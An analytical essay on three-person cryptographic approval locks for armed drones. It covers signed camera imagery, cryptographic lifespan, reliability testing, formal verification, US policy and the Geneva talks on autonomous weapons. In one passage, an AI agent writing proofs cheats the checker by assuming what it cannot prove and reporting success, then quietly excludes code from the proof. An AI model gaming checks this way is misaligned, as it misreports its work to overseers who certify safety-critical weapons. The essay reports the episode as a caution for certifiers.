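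Independent sensing, such as a camera with its own signing chip, would make it harder to create a false picture. The gate sends the camera the random number for the current request, and the camera signs the full image and that number before the image reaches the flight computer. If the software then alters the image or substitutes an old one, the approvers' devices will detect the change. A 20-kilobyte image would take about 17 seconds to send at 9,600 bits per second, so it would need to travel over the faster video link, where the signature would still protect it.

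A signed image can still mislead the approvers. The drone's software may control where the camera points and when to request approval, and a good decoy looks like a real target even in an authentic photograph. A second drone viewing from another angle would help with both problems, especially if its images reached one approver through a separate computer. But two drones that run the same recognition software may make the same mistake.

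Better images also cannot stop the software from steering toward a different vehicle in the seconds after approval. To detect such a switch, the gate would need its own independent sensor, such as the small tracker described earlier.

### How long the cryptography lasts

Weapons often stay in service after the cryptography of their time has become obsolete. The Phalanx gun, for example, has been in service since 1980. A lock built that year with DES, then the standard American cipher, would have been obsolete by the end of the 1990s.

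Newer cryptographic methods can also fail quickly. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not break, had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that halved HAWK's effective key length. One researcher had developed it with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, in about 60 hours and for roughly $100,000. For a small version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, but HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July (*Beyond LWE*, 2026).

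Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no weapon was at risk, but a drone designer with a slow radio link could reasonably have chosen it for its main attraction, efficiency. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green is particularly concerned that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. He expects ciphers that use one shared secret key to hold up well, but he is less sure about public-key methods, which depend on a handful of mathematical problems that too few people have studied.

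Shared secret keys may be mathematically safer than public-key signatures, but each gate would have to store secrets that could create approvals, and someone who captured the drone might extract them. Public-key signatures avoid this risk but are more likely to need replacing.

Replaceable algorithms let an army respond to a discovery like the HAWK attack without scrapping its weapons. But anyone who can install a new algorithm may be able to install one that accepts every approval. If the gate checks updates with the signature method that has failed, an attacker could forge an update. Designers could protect updates with a different method, or allow them only through a physical connector at a depot. They could also require two unrelated types of signature on every approval, so an attacker would have to break both.

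Whether a lock needs updates depends on how long the weapon will be kept. A lock in a reusable aircraft or in a munition stored for 20 years needs them, but one in a one-way drone flown a month after delivery hardly does.

Attackers seldom need to break the cryptography, however. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that the company's own systems signed the thieves' transactions and that nobody stole its keys. Binance said the intruders had reached its engineers' devices with the help of a tampered download, a fake recruitment process and the company's own AI tools (EconoTimes, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026).

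Exchanges let their systems sign such payments without a person approving each one, so the comparison with a lock that requires three people to approve is imperfect. It becomes much closer if a busy drone unit sets its devices to approve automatically, and a longer key would not stop the unit from doing so.

### Drones that never had a lock

Anyone who builds a drone from commercial parts, such as the minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone, can leave out the lock. *Post-Westgate SWAT* (2014) argued that cheap, widely available robot parts made an effective ban on lethal autonomous weapons highly unlikely. The same reasoning suggests that a lock will restrain only people who choose to use it.

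One response is to control the hardware. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says hardware is easier to govern than other ingredients of AI, at least in principle. It describes a possible bottleneck in the manufacture of autonomous weapons, but says the feasibility is unclear. Cameras, motors and small computers would be poor bottlenecks because civilian industry needs them in huge numbers. Military fuzes would be better because fewer companies make them. A government could require a lock in every fuze it buys, but this would not affect a group that makes its own munitions.

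*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) proposes putting AI guards inside weapons. In response to the objection that hackers will discard the guards, it suggests building the controls into hardware that can't be changed. That may stop somebody from altering a finished weapon, but not from building another without the guard.

Locks can still be useful to an army that adopts them, even though the substitution argument is right that they cannot keep autonomous drones from an enemy, a terrorist group or a government that wants them. The United States installed locks on its nuclear weapons to control those in allied hands, although the locks had no effect on Soviet weapons. A drone's lock can prevent a software fault from setting off an attack, an intruder from turning the drone's weapon on its own side, and a single soldier from firing without permission.

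The comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down when soldiers can easily obtain an unlocked alternative. A missile crew could not build a second missile in a workshop, but a drone unit can build a second drone, and jamming gives it a reason to do so. Suppose an army flies 10,000 armed sorties a month, that ten would end in an accidental or unauthorized attack without locks, and that a lock would prevent nine of those ten. If every drone has a lock, one such attack remains. If units fly 60% of their sorties with unlocked drones that they built themselves, the expected number is

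6 + 0.4 = 6.4.

The army would have paid for the locks and lost some legitimate attacks to jamming, yet most of the danger would remain. Even a lock that never failed would only reduce the figure to 6. The army would gain far more by controlling who receives detonators and by giving its units a locked drone that works well enough that they stop building their own.

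## Whether the lock can be certified as reliable

Before an army issues locked drones, somebody has to certify that the lock works. The certificate's main claim could be that a gate of a given design, running a given version of its program at temperatures between −30 and 50°C, does not pass a firing signal unless three different enrolled people have signed the current request. This claim does not cover whether the weapon fires when three people do approve, so a gate that never let anything fire would satisfy it.

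The lock's correct behavior can be specified more precisely than that of the target-recognition software. The lock's input is a message of a few hundred bytes, and a written rule determines whether it should open for each possible message. The software's input is an image, and no rule written in advance gives the right label for every picture of a muddy vehicle under a tarpaulin. Testers can only measure how often the software is right on a set of images, and the enemy can then change what its vehicles look like.

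If the gate is physically separate from the flight computer, an army could also replace the recognition software every week without recertifying the gate. Engineers could certify the gate's comparisons of the weapon's identity, the random number and the time limit this precisely, but not those of the place and the target, which depend on sensors. A certificate could therefore guarantee that three people had just approved an attack by this particular weapon, but it could give only a measured error rate for whether the weapon then hit the object they had seen.

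### Three million trials without a failure

Suppose the army wants the gate to pass an unauthorized firing signal less than once in a million attempts, the figure in the fuze standard. Engineers send it unauthorized commands again and again and count how often it opens. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small.

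A gate that fails once in a million trials has about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of getting through three million trials without a failure. Three million clean trials therefore support a lower failure rate with 95% confidence. In general, the number of clean trials needed for that confidence is about 3 divided by the failure rate. A hundred clean trials support only a failure rate below 3%, though they might look convincing at a demonstration.

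| Kind of trial | Speed | Time for three million |
|---|---|---|
| The gate's program on a simulator | 10 a second | 3.5 days |
| Real gates on 100 test benches | 1 a minute on each bench | 3 weeks |
| Armed drones on a firing range | 100 flights a day | 82 years |

The fastest trials are the least realistic, because a simulated gate has no switch to weld shut and no connector to get wet.

Butler and Finelli applied similar reasoning to aircraft in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If flight-control software is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with a single test copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Correcting errors as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the last error that must be removed would take too long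 to appear. Extrapolating from data on six programs, they estimated that this would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Flight-control software is hard to test partly because it makes ten or more decisions a second. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a slow system that engineers can test quickly. In their example, software that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input would need about 16 months of testing to reach the same standard. A gate in a one-way drone may only ever receive one request, so it fits this exception unusually well. Butler and Finelli warn that checking each answer often takes longer than running the program, but engineers can check a gate's answer quickly with a meter on the firing wire.

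Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect. For an observer who starts with no other knowledge, the chance of getting through t more trials after t₀ clean ones is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After three million trials without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next three million. If an army flew 120,000 armed sorties a year and, pessimistically, each exposed the gate to one unauthorized signal, the chance of at least one failure in the first year would be 120,000 / 3,120,000, or about 4%.

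A tester who corrects a fault on trial 2,900,000 has to start the trials again because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. The maker's reputation adds little evidence that the lock is reliable. If a company's first ten designs all met the target, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it.

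An army could not justify shorter tests by having three teams write the checking program separately, opening the gate only if all three versions agree, and multiplying the three failure rates together. That calculation assumes the versions fail independently, and they may not, just as barriers that share a cause of failure do not. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which several versions failed on the same input far more often than independent errors would have. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody.

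Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, which made doubts about the test equipment more important. A meter that reads the firing wire once a millisecond could miss a much shorter pulse, making a faulty gate appear to have a perfect record. They also denied having set a fixed limit in their earlier work on what testing can show, since a nuclear protection system with a few lines of code differs greatly from air traffic control. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A gate with a few hundred lines of code looks like a good candidate.

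### Proofs that cover every input

These figures, like the 1968 nuclear criteria, cover only accidents, whereas an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose the gate's program wrongly accepts a signature made entirely of zeros, as several versions of Java did until 2022. A 64-byte signature has 2⁵¹² possible values, so random testing would almost certainly miss the fault, and the measured failure rate would look excellent. An attacker who read the program might notice the fault and could then open the gate every time.

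Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Engineers first write the specification in a logical language. For the gate, it might state that the firing output can be on only if three different enrolled keys have validly signed the current random number and the timer has not run out. The engineers then give each program instruction a mathematical meaning and prove that no sequence of instructions can turn the output on while any of those conditions is false. A separate proof-checking program confirms every step. For the faulty program, the proof would fail at the line that lets the zeros through.

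The lock's main property suits formal proof. Littlewood and Strigini, who were sceptical of most claims about software, gave a very similar property, that an output appears only if two modules agree, as an example of something engineers can prove. In 1993 they thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem.

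### The helicopter test

The best-known trial of verified software on an aircraft is HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2013, professional penetration testers attacked the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the testers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that they needed less than an hour, and that a hobby quadcopter was even easier to attack.

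The engineers then divided the software on the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground, into partitions running on a small operating-system kernel called seL4. A kernel controls the hardware and each program's access to memory. Mathematical proofs show that seL4 prevents partitions from interacting except through permitted channels. The engineers therefore did not need to verify the whole helicopter. The camera software could stay unverified in its own partition, as long as a trusted component checked commands before they reached the flight computer.

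The attack team received the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and compiled programs. DARPA's *HACMS* states that the team then tried for six weeks to break into the rebuilt system and failed. Next, the programme gave the attackers full control of the camera partition, as if an earlier attack had succeeded, and they could not break out of it. In February 2017 the engineers repeated the test in flight, with two test pilots on board according to DARPA. One attack came from the camera software and another from a compromised USB stick. The attackers compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

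This is stronger evidence than most security tests provide, because the attackers knew the design. But it shows only what one team could do in a limited time, and its final report described the vehicles as resilient to "most forms of attack". The flight computer still ran an unverified commercial operating system, and no single proof covered the whole aircraft.

Cofer and colleagues also assumed that every command from an authorized user was legitimate. They write that "no straightforward mitigation is possible" if an attacker takes over that user's identity. Requiring three people to authenticate reduces this weakness, because an attacker would need to take over three identities.

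The gate may not need seL4, since a small chip that runs one program has no partitions to keep apart. The approvers' devices need it more, because each must receive images, display a message and protect a signing key. A fault in the image viewer should not let an intruder alter the displayed message or use the key.

Proofs used to take too much work for most weapons. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the first proof of the kernel at 11 person-years for about 8,500 lines of code and says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By this rule, if the gate's specification were a twentieth as large, the proof would take 1/400 of the work, or about ten days. That estimate is surely too optimistic, because cryptographic code is hard to verify, but it shows how much work a designer can save by keeping the gate simple.

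### Faults outside the proof

The seL4 researchers warn in Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated", which may differ from what the engineers meant. Proofs also rest on assumptions, and several serious faults in seL4 have been found in those assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a fault that let a program with enough privileges crash the kernel. The fault affected some verified versions for 32-bit Arm chips, because the proofs had assumed that one set of memory operations worked correctly. A worse fault, in an unverified version for Intel-type chips, could let attackers run their own code inside the kernel.

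A crash matters less in a lock than in most computers, provided that the switch breaks the firing circuit when the program stops. But an attacker who can run their own code on the lock could unlock the weapon.

Engineers then audited parts of the code that the proofs do not cover. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the AI company Anthropic reported a number of the issues that the next release fixed. Even for the verified versions, the foundation's *Verified Configurations* explains that the proofs leave out debugging interfaces and the kernel's start-up. Both omissions would matter for a gate, because a captor could connect to a debugging port and a drone's battery may dip low enough to restart the electronics in flight.

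Another likely gap is the parser, the code that reads a message and separates it into parts. DARPA blames faulty parsers for a significant share of successful attacks. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a compression program whose main calculations had been verified. A misleading file could still crash it because nobody had verified the code that reads file headers. A gate's parser handles whatever an enemy transmits, so the proof should begin with the raw bytes from the radio.

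### Proofs written by AI

Proofs became much easier to produce during 2026. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported that two leading AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, had failed to prove a sample theorem from seL4 that human experts had proved in three steps. By the autumn, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had used AI agents to verify all of xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The work took 102 days, produced about 1.6 million lines of proof and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel.

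The proof applies to the compiled program that the processor runs, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. It shows that the system never does anything forbidden, which is called safety, but not that the system will eventually do what a user asks. Certifying a lock requires the same kind of guarantee, because the certificate only has to establish that the weapon will not fire without approvals, not that it will fire once they are given.

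Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, used AI agents to write and verify security software, including cryptography. He estimates, based on a single comparison, that the agents needed 20 to 40 times less human supervision time than comparable work by hand. In one program, an agent swapped two values in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the values, and the error appeared only when the program tried to communicate with standard software. A gate and an approver's device could share a mistake like this, so engineers should test each against equipment from a different supplier.

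An agent also cheated by telling the checker to assume statements it could not prove and then reporting success. After Philipp's team prohibited this, the agent excluded sections of code from the proof instead. Anyone certifying a gate would therefore have to read the list of assumptions and exclusions as well as the result.

They would also need to ask which property the proof covers. For ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant signature method, Philipp's agents proved that the code has no errors such as reading outside its memory. A lock also depends on the code accepting only valid signatures, which the agents checked with standard test cases but did not prove.

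### The American route to approval

No American procedure appears to exist specifically for a three-person gate, but several existing reviews would cover parts of it.

The first is a system safety analysis under MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's general safety standard. Engineers list the hazards, rate the severity and probability of each, and reduce the risk as far as practicable. An official then accepts the remaining risk, and a higher risk requires a more senior official. An unapproved shot could kill someone, so the 2012 edition would class it as catastrophic. Even if engineers showed it to be "improbable", the lowest probability short of eliminating the hazard, the standard would still rate the risk as medium.

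MIL-STD-882 also gives developers a reason to fit a lock. It requires the most rigorous analysis and testing for software that can cause a catastrophe by itself, and an independent safeguard can reduce that burden. But the standard defines mishaps as unintentional, so developers need a separate security assessment to cover intruders.

The Pentagon's 2007 safety guide for unmanned systems contains the recommendation most similar to the lock. It recommends that firing require at least two independent, validated messages in the correct order. Each must result from a separate action by an authorized "entity", and none should come from the platform that carries the weapon. The guide asks for separate actions but not separate people, so one operator could send both messages by pressing two buttons. A reviewer who already applies this rule would probably find a three-person lock easy to understand.

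If the gate is part of a fuze, it goes before a fuze safety board, such as the Army board that Janow chaired. The reviewers compare the design with MIL-STD-1316 and examine drawings, analyses of how faults could combine, and the results of drop, vibration and temperature tests. They would focus much more on whether a failure in the gate could arm the munition early than on whether an intruder could enrol a false approver. A gate that controls only a grenade dropper might go to a different board, because the grenade's fuze would be unchanged.

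DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of weapons that use AI or act autonomously. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the complete system in realistic missions. Of the four reviews, this is the best chance to find out whether approvers look at the images, how often jamming keeps the weapon locked, and whether a frustrated unit tries to bypass the lock.

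The directive on autonomous weapons sets the overall standard for this evidence. In 2012 it required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon would work as anticipated, but since 2023 it has required only "sufficient confidence" that it will. The new wording is more accurate, because testing can't ensure that a complex system will never fail, but the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. A reviewer could demand a figure for the lock, such as 95% confidence in a failure rate below one in a million, along with a proof that it resists deliberate attacks. Almost any figure for recognition software would be open to dispute, because conditions change during a war.

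None of these procedures appears to require a formal proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes a general deadlock in certification, in which regulators will not require verification until the technology matures and companies will not invest in it until regulators require it. The abstracts also report that drafters of a European standard for operating systems have accepted three additions that would use formal verification. The European law behind that standard exempts products made exclusively for defence, so it would not force a weapons manufacturer to follow the standard.

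### Changes that invalidate a certificate

A certificate applies to one design, but drones change often. The directive requires new tests after a change, to confirm that safety features still work. After an update to the gate's program, engineers could rerun the three million simulated trials in half a week and run the proof checker on the new version. The checker will reject a proof that no longer fits the code, and AI agents should make it easier to write a new one. Replacing the compiler also counts as a change, even if the source code stays the same. The July 2026 release of seL4 had to work around a compiler version that translated one function incorrectly.

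The approvers' public keys will change more often than anything else about the lock. If the lock had to be recertified for each new list of keys, no unit could use it. The certificate should therefore cover any valid list, and the process for adding and removing approvers should be inspected separately.

Substituted chips are harder to detect. A manufacturer facing a shortage may fit a replacement with the same published specification, but the new switch may tend to fail closed where the old one failed open. A proof about the program would not reveal this, because it assumes the hardware works as described. Heiser writes that if the hardware is faulty or someone physically manipulates it, "all bets are off". The army could list approved parts and test samples from each batch. By the same rule of three, 300 clean samples would support a claim that fewer than 1% of the gates in a large batch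 are faulty. Testing 300 cheap gates is reasonable for a batch of 10,000, but it would probably miss a fault that affects one gate in 5,000.

A field repair can invalidate the lock's certification in minutes. A technician replacing a damaged cable might connect the detonator directly to the flight computer, perhaps by mistake, and the drone would still fly normally. Units could replace the gate and its wiring as one sealed part, and test before each flight that the gate blocks a harmless pulse. This test would catch a gate that is stuck open, but it would catch a wire that bypasses the gate only if the technician measured at the detonator's end.

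The certificate also depends on assumptions about people. If approvers leave their unlocked devices with the operator, the gate still meets its specification, so further hardware tests would not reveal the problem. The certificate could instead allow a unit to use the weapon only if it passes unannounced inspections and its approvers perform well on recorded test cases.

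## What laws and treaties require, and how compliance could be shown

No published law, treaty or military directive appears to require a three-person lock on a drone. The closest rules call for human judgment in general terms. They leave each army to decide how many people approve an attack, how far in advance, and whether hardware or software enforces their decision.

### What the Pentagon requires

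The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a human in the loop. Three people studying one truck before a strike would satisfy the standard, but so might one commander who authorizes a weapon a day in advance to attack any enemy radar it finds. The directive no longer has a specific rule for lost communications links.

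Most autonomous weapons need the consent of three senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon enters service, all three must agree again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. This is a 3-of-3 rule for approving a type of weapon, and the officials take no part in later attacks. They review the weapon again only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

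At the first review, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets and includes protection against tampering. At the second, they also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended. Quick reprogramming suits target-recognition software but not a gate, whose program should be hard to change. A drone that runs the recognition software and the gate on separate processors could probably satisfy the reviewers without weakening the lock.

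However, these officials might never review a drone with a three-person lock on every engagement. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, as long as they have no mode meant for autonomous operation. A lock that no software setting can bypass would be good evidence that a drone has no such mode. This gives manufacturers only a weak reason to fit one, because a drone with a single operator and an "approve" button would qualify for the same exemption at much lower cost.

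The exemption also depends on what people approve. Under the directive's definitions, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is only a class of targets. If three people signed an order before launch to attack any tank of that model, the drone would still be an autonomous weapon and need the senior reviews. The directive doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, so a drone that a pilot steers into its target over an optical fibre may fall outside it.

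The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can also rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The provisions described here date from January 2023, and the White House ordered a revision in June 2026 in memorandum NSPM-11.

### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal attack. The Pentagon could not change this minimum by itself, but commanders in the field could waive it when a mission required it, as long as somebody notified Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

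ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. It presents five seconds as the minimum that might work. One of the two studies it cites on this point tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, and their task is easier than deciding whether a blurred figure is holding a rifle.

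ARI's own account of the Patriot shootdowns suggests that five seconds is too short. ARI argues that an operator cannot take in a machine's recommendation and override it in ten seconds or less. It also says the crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds, whereas the British inquiry reported a minute. ARI accepts that time alone does not produce good judgment, and it also wants training and better displays.

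The proposal leaves unclear whether the weapon fires if nobody responds within five seconds. ARI describes semi-autonomous operation as the legal baseline, which suggests that the weapon must wait for approval. But it also describes the five seconds as preserving "some possibility of intervention", which suggests that the weapon fires unless someone stops it. In that case, a drone that had lost its link would wait five seconds for an operator who could not reach it, and then attack. If the weapon must wait for approval, the law would in effect require one person to approve each attack, and that requirement would matter much more than the five seconds.

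A three-person gate could enforce a minimum decision time. It already starts a timer when it sends a request, so if messages took one second each way, it could ensure at least five seconds for the decision by rejecting any approval that came back in under seven. In the earlier example, the fastest approver needed six seconds to decide, so the rule would not have delayed anybody. It would catch an approver who taps the screen as soon as a request appears, but not one who waits out the minimum without considering the request.

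ARI's second proposal would require an AI system to meet standards for robustness, human oversight, explainability and other properties before the Pentagon awards a contract for it. A document called a model card would list the system's training data, the conditions in which it had passed tests, its known failures, and the uses to avoid. To show why this is needed, ARI cites Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for finding objects of interest in surveillance images. Its developers had trained it on images from Afghanistan, and it was little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine in 2022 until they added satellite images of that country.

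ARI wants these checks early because a weapons program gains supporters once money is being spent on it, and soldiers come to depend on equipment they already have. The same reasoning favors deciding on a lock early. A buyer can ask for a gate in a new munition's firing circuit at little extra cost, but adding one to 50,000 finished munitions would mean opening each one.

### The Geneva conference

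An American law would bind only American forces. Most diplomacy on an international rule takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its parties asked a group of government experts to study autonomous weapons, and the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. In November the parties met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a binding treaty.

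They did not agree to start. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. In the terms used for locks, this is a 128-of-128 rule, which prevents unwanted action very well but makes wanted action very hard to approve. On the day the talks opened, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) named the two countries most likely to object. The talks ended shortly before 5 am on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session.

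Accounts differ on who was responsible. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) says the Guardian emphasized Russian objections. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames opposition from big arms producers, including the United States. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

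Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the other side and wanted countries to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Most governments at the conference shared their view that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, published its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although Jurist describes the same 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

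The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Countries will not decide whether it binds them until the drafting is finished. They will need consensus again, so any country that dislikes the text in 2028 can block it or insist that it stay voluntary. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Some negotiators defended it as better than nothing, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

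A lock that required approval for each engagement would address one of the main concerns of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that people who use autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. Approvers who had just examined an accurate image of the target would know. But one approver would be enough for this. A treaty that required a human to choose every target would probably let each country decide whether to require one approver or three.

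Such a treaty would also have to deal with cheating, because a drone that waits for an operator can look identical from the outside to one that doesn't.

### A sealed record of every attack

The most detailed answer to this problem is Gubrud and Altmann's 2013 proposal, under which a weapon's operator and commander would carry personal keys. Gubrud and Altmann considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option. Inspectors would need to see all of the software, which no army would allow, and somebody could switch the option back on after the inspectors left. Gubrud and Altmann therefore wanted countries to prove after an attack that a person had controlled it.

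Their scheme works in six steps.

1. **Identify.** The console records the identity codes from the operator's and commander's keys.
2. **Record.** The console saves what the operator sees and every command it receives, along with video of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. **Seal.** When the operator orders the attack, a recorder on the console takes the last stretch of this data and computes a hash, the kind of digital fingerprint described earlier. It stores the hash with the exact time. Gubrud and Altmann call the recorder a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, anyone may know how its hardware and software work.
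4. **Match.** A second glass box on the weapon detects the shot, notes the time and makes a hash of the weapon's own data. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its sealed hash to this second box.
5. **Collect.** Inspectors from a treaty organization visit from time to time, check that the boxes work, and copy the hashes and times. The country keeps the recordings.
6. **Challenge.** If there is good reason to suspect that a weapon attacked autonomously, the organization asks for the recording of that attack. Inspectors compute its hash and compare it with the one they already hold.

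Suppose the console sealed its record at 14:03:20 and the weapon fired at 14:03:22. That order is consistent with a human command. If the weapon had fired at 14:03:18, the command could not have caused the shot. This test requires the two clocks to agree closely. A console clock running three seconds fast would date the command after the shot and make the lawful attack look like a violation.

The hash lets a country keep a video secret, since nobody can reconstruct the video from it. It also reveals tampering, because the hash would no longer match if an officer later altered a single frame. Gubrud and Altmann write that anyone who stole the organization's database would find only "strings of gibberish". That seems to understate the risk, since each hash comes with a time. A thief could see how many attacks each console had ordered and at what hours, which would be useful to an enemy during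 a war.

### What the record can prove

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the recording since the glass box sealed it. The second box adds evidence that this weapon was in contact with this console at the time of the attack. Together they make it difficult to claim falsely, in an investigation months later, that a human was operating the weapon.

Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the order, and keys and video recordings don't do so. A commander can leave a key with the operator, and a video of hands does not show whose hands they are. The video also cannot show whether the operator was paying attention.

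A false recording is a bigger problem, because a hash seals it as securely as a true one. A government that planned ahead could let software choose the target, send the attack command through the console, and feed the recorder an artificial video of an operator's hands, and the records would all match. Inspectors could make this harder by checking the cameras and wiring, but they would have to find the substitution during an occasional visit.

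The scheme also fits the drones of 2013 better than those of 2026. It was designed for weapons that can still hand over their data after launching a missile or firing a gun. A one-way drone destroys its glass box when it explodes, so inspectors have only the console's half of the evidence. The drone could transmit its data just before impact, but jamming often cuts the link in those last seconds, which would leave the same gap in the records whether or not the attack was lawful.

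An unregistered weapon would leave no sealed record. If this scheme had been in force and Russia had ignored it, investigators in Zaporizhzhia would still have had only the wreckage to study.

The scheme could detect violations, but it would do little to prevent them. The keys might stop someone who doesn't have them from using the weapon, but once both keys are in place, the glass boxes only record and can't interrupt the firing circuit. Prevention would depend on governments fearing that inspectors would catch them. Gubrud and Altmann propose opening a recording only when there is evidence of a violation. Random checks would be a stronger deterrent. If 50 of a country's 10,000 attacks were autonomous and inspectors examined 200 at random, they would have about a 64% chance of picking at least one of the 50. But few armies would agree to show outsiders 200 recordings of attacks that nobody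 had complained about, and even a successful check would come after the unlawful attacks had happened.

A three-person gate and a glass box would compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. The gate can stop an unapproved attack, and its three signatures identify the approvers' devices. But the country controls those devices, so after an unlawful attack it could use them to sign a false approval and claim it came before the attack. Inspectors could check that claim if a glass box sealed signed messages before the weapon fired. Neither the gate nor the glass box would reveal that a government had programmed all three approvers' devices to sign automatically.

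### Arguments for making the lock compulsory

One argument for mandating locks is that they could prevent accidents when recognition software misidentifies a target. ARI points out that older systems such as Aegis follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace an error afterwards. A trained neural network can be wrong without warning when conditions differ from its training, and an enemy can cause errors deliberately. In one demonstration, pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition program classify it with high confidence as a speed limit sign. Soldiers could try something similar with paint on a vehicle. A compulsory lock would give people a chance to catch such errors before the drone fires, although the experiments on automation bias suggest that they would sometimes approve the shot anyway.

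The accountability argument is that somebody should answer for every attack. Gubrud and Altmann hold that commanders and operators should not escape responsibility by blaming the system's limits, because they should not use a system that gives them too little information. Three signatures would help by giving investigators three names, but those three people could blame one another, so a mandate should specify what each of them is responsible for. If the target turned out to be an ambulance, the operator who identified it as a truck would then bear more responsibility than the commander who confirmed that no friendly troops were nearby.

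A voluntary lock might achieve both aims in a careful army. A mandate matters most in an army under pressure, where removing the lock gives a commander more speed immediately and any accident comes later. ARI wants a statute for a similar reason: it would shift the burden of justification onto officers who want to take people out of a decision.

### Arguments against

Speed is the most common objection. ARI cites reports that American forces used AI to produce targets much faster during the 2026 war with Iran. It accepts that this is a real military advantage but also notes that there were targeting errors. Critics of a mandate could reasonably fear that requiring three approvals for every target would eliminate that advantage.

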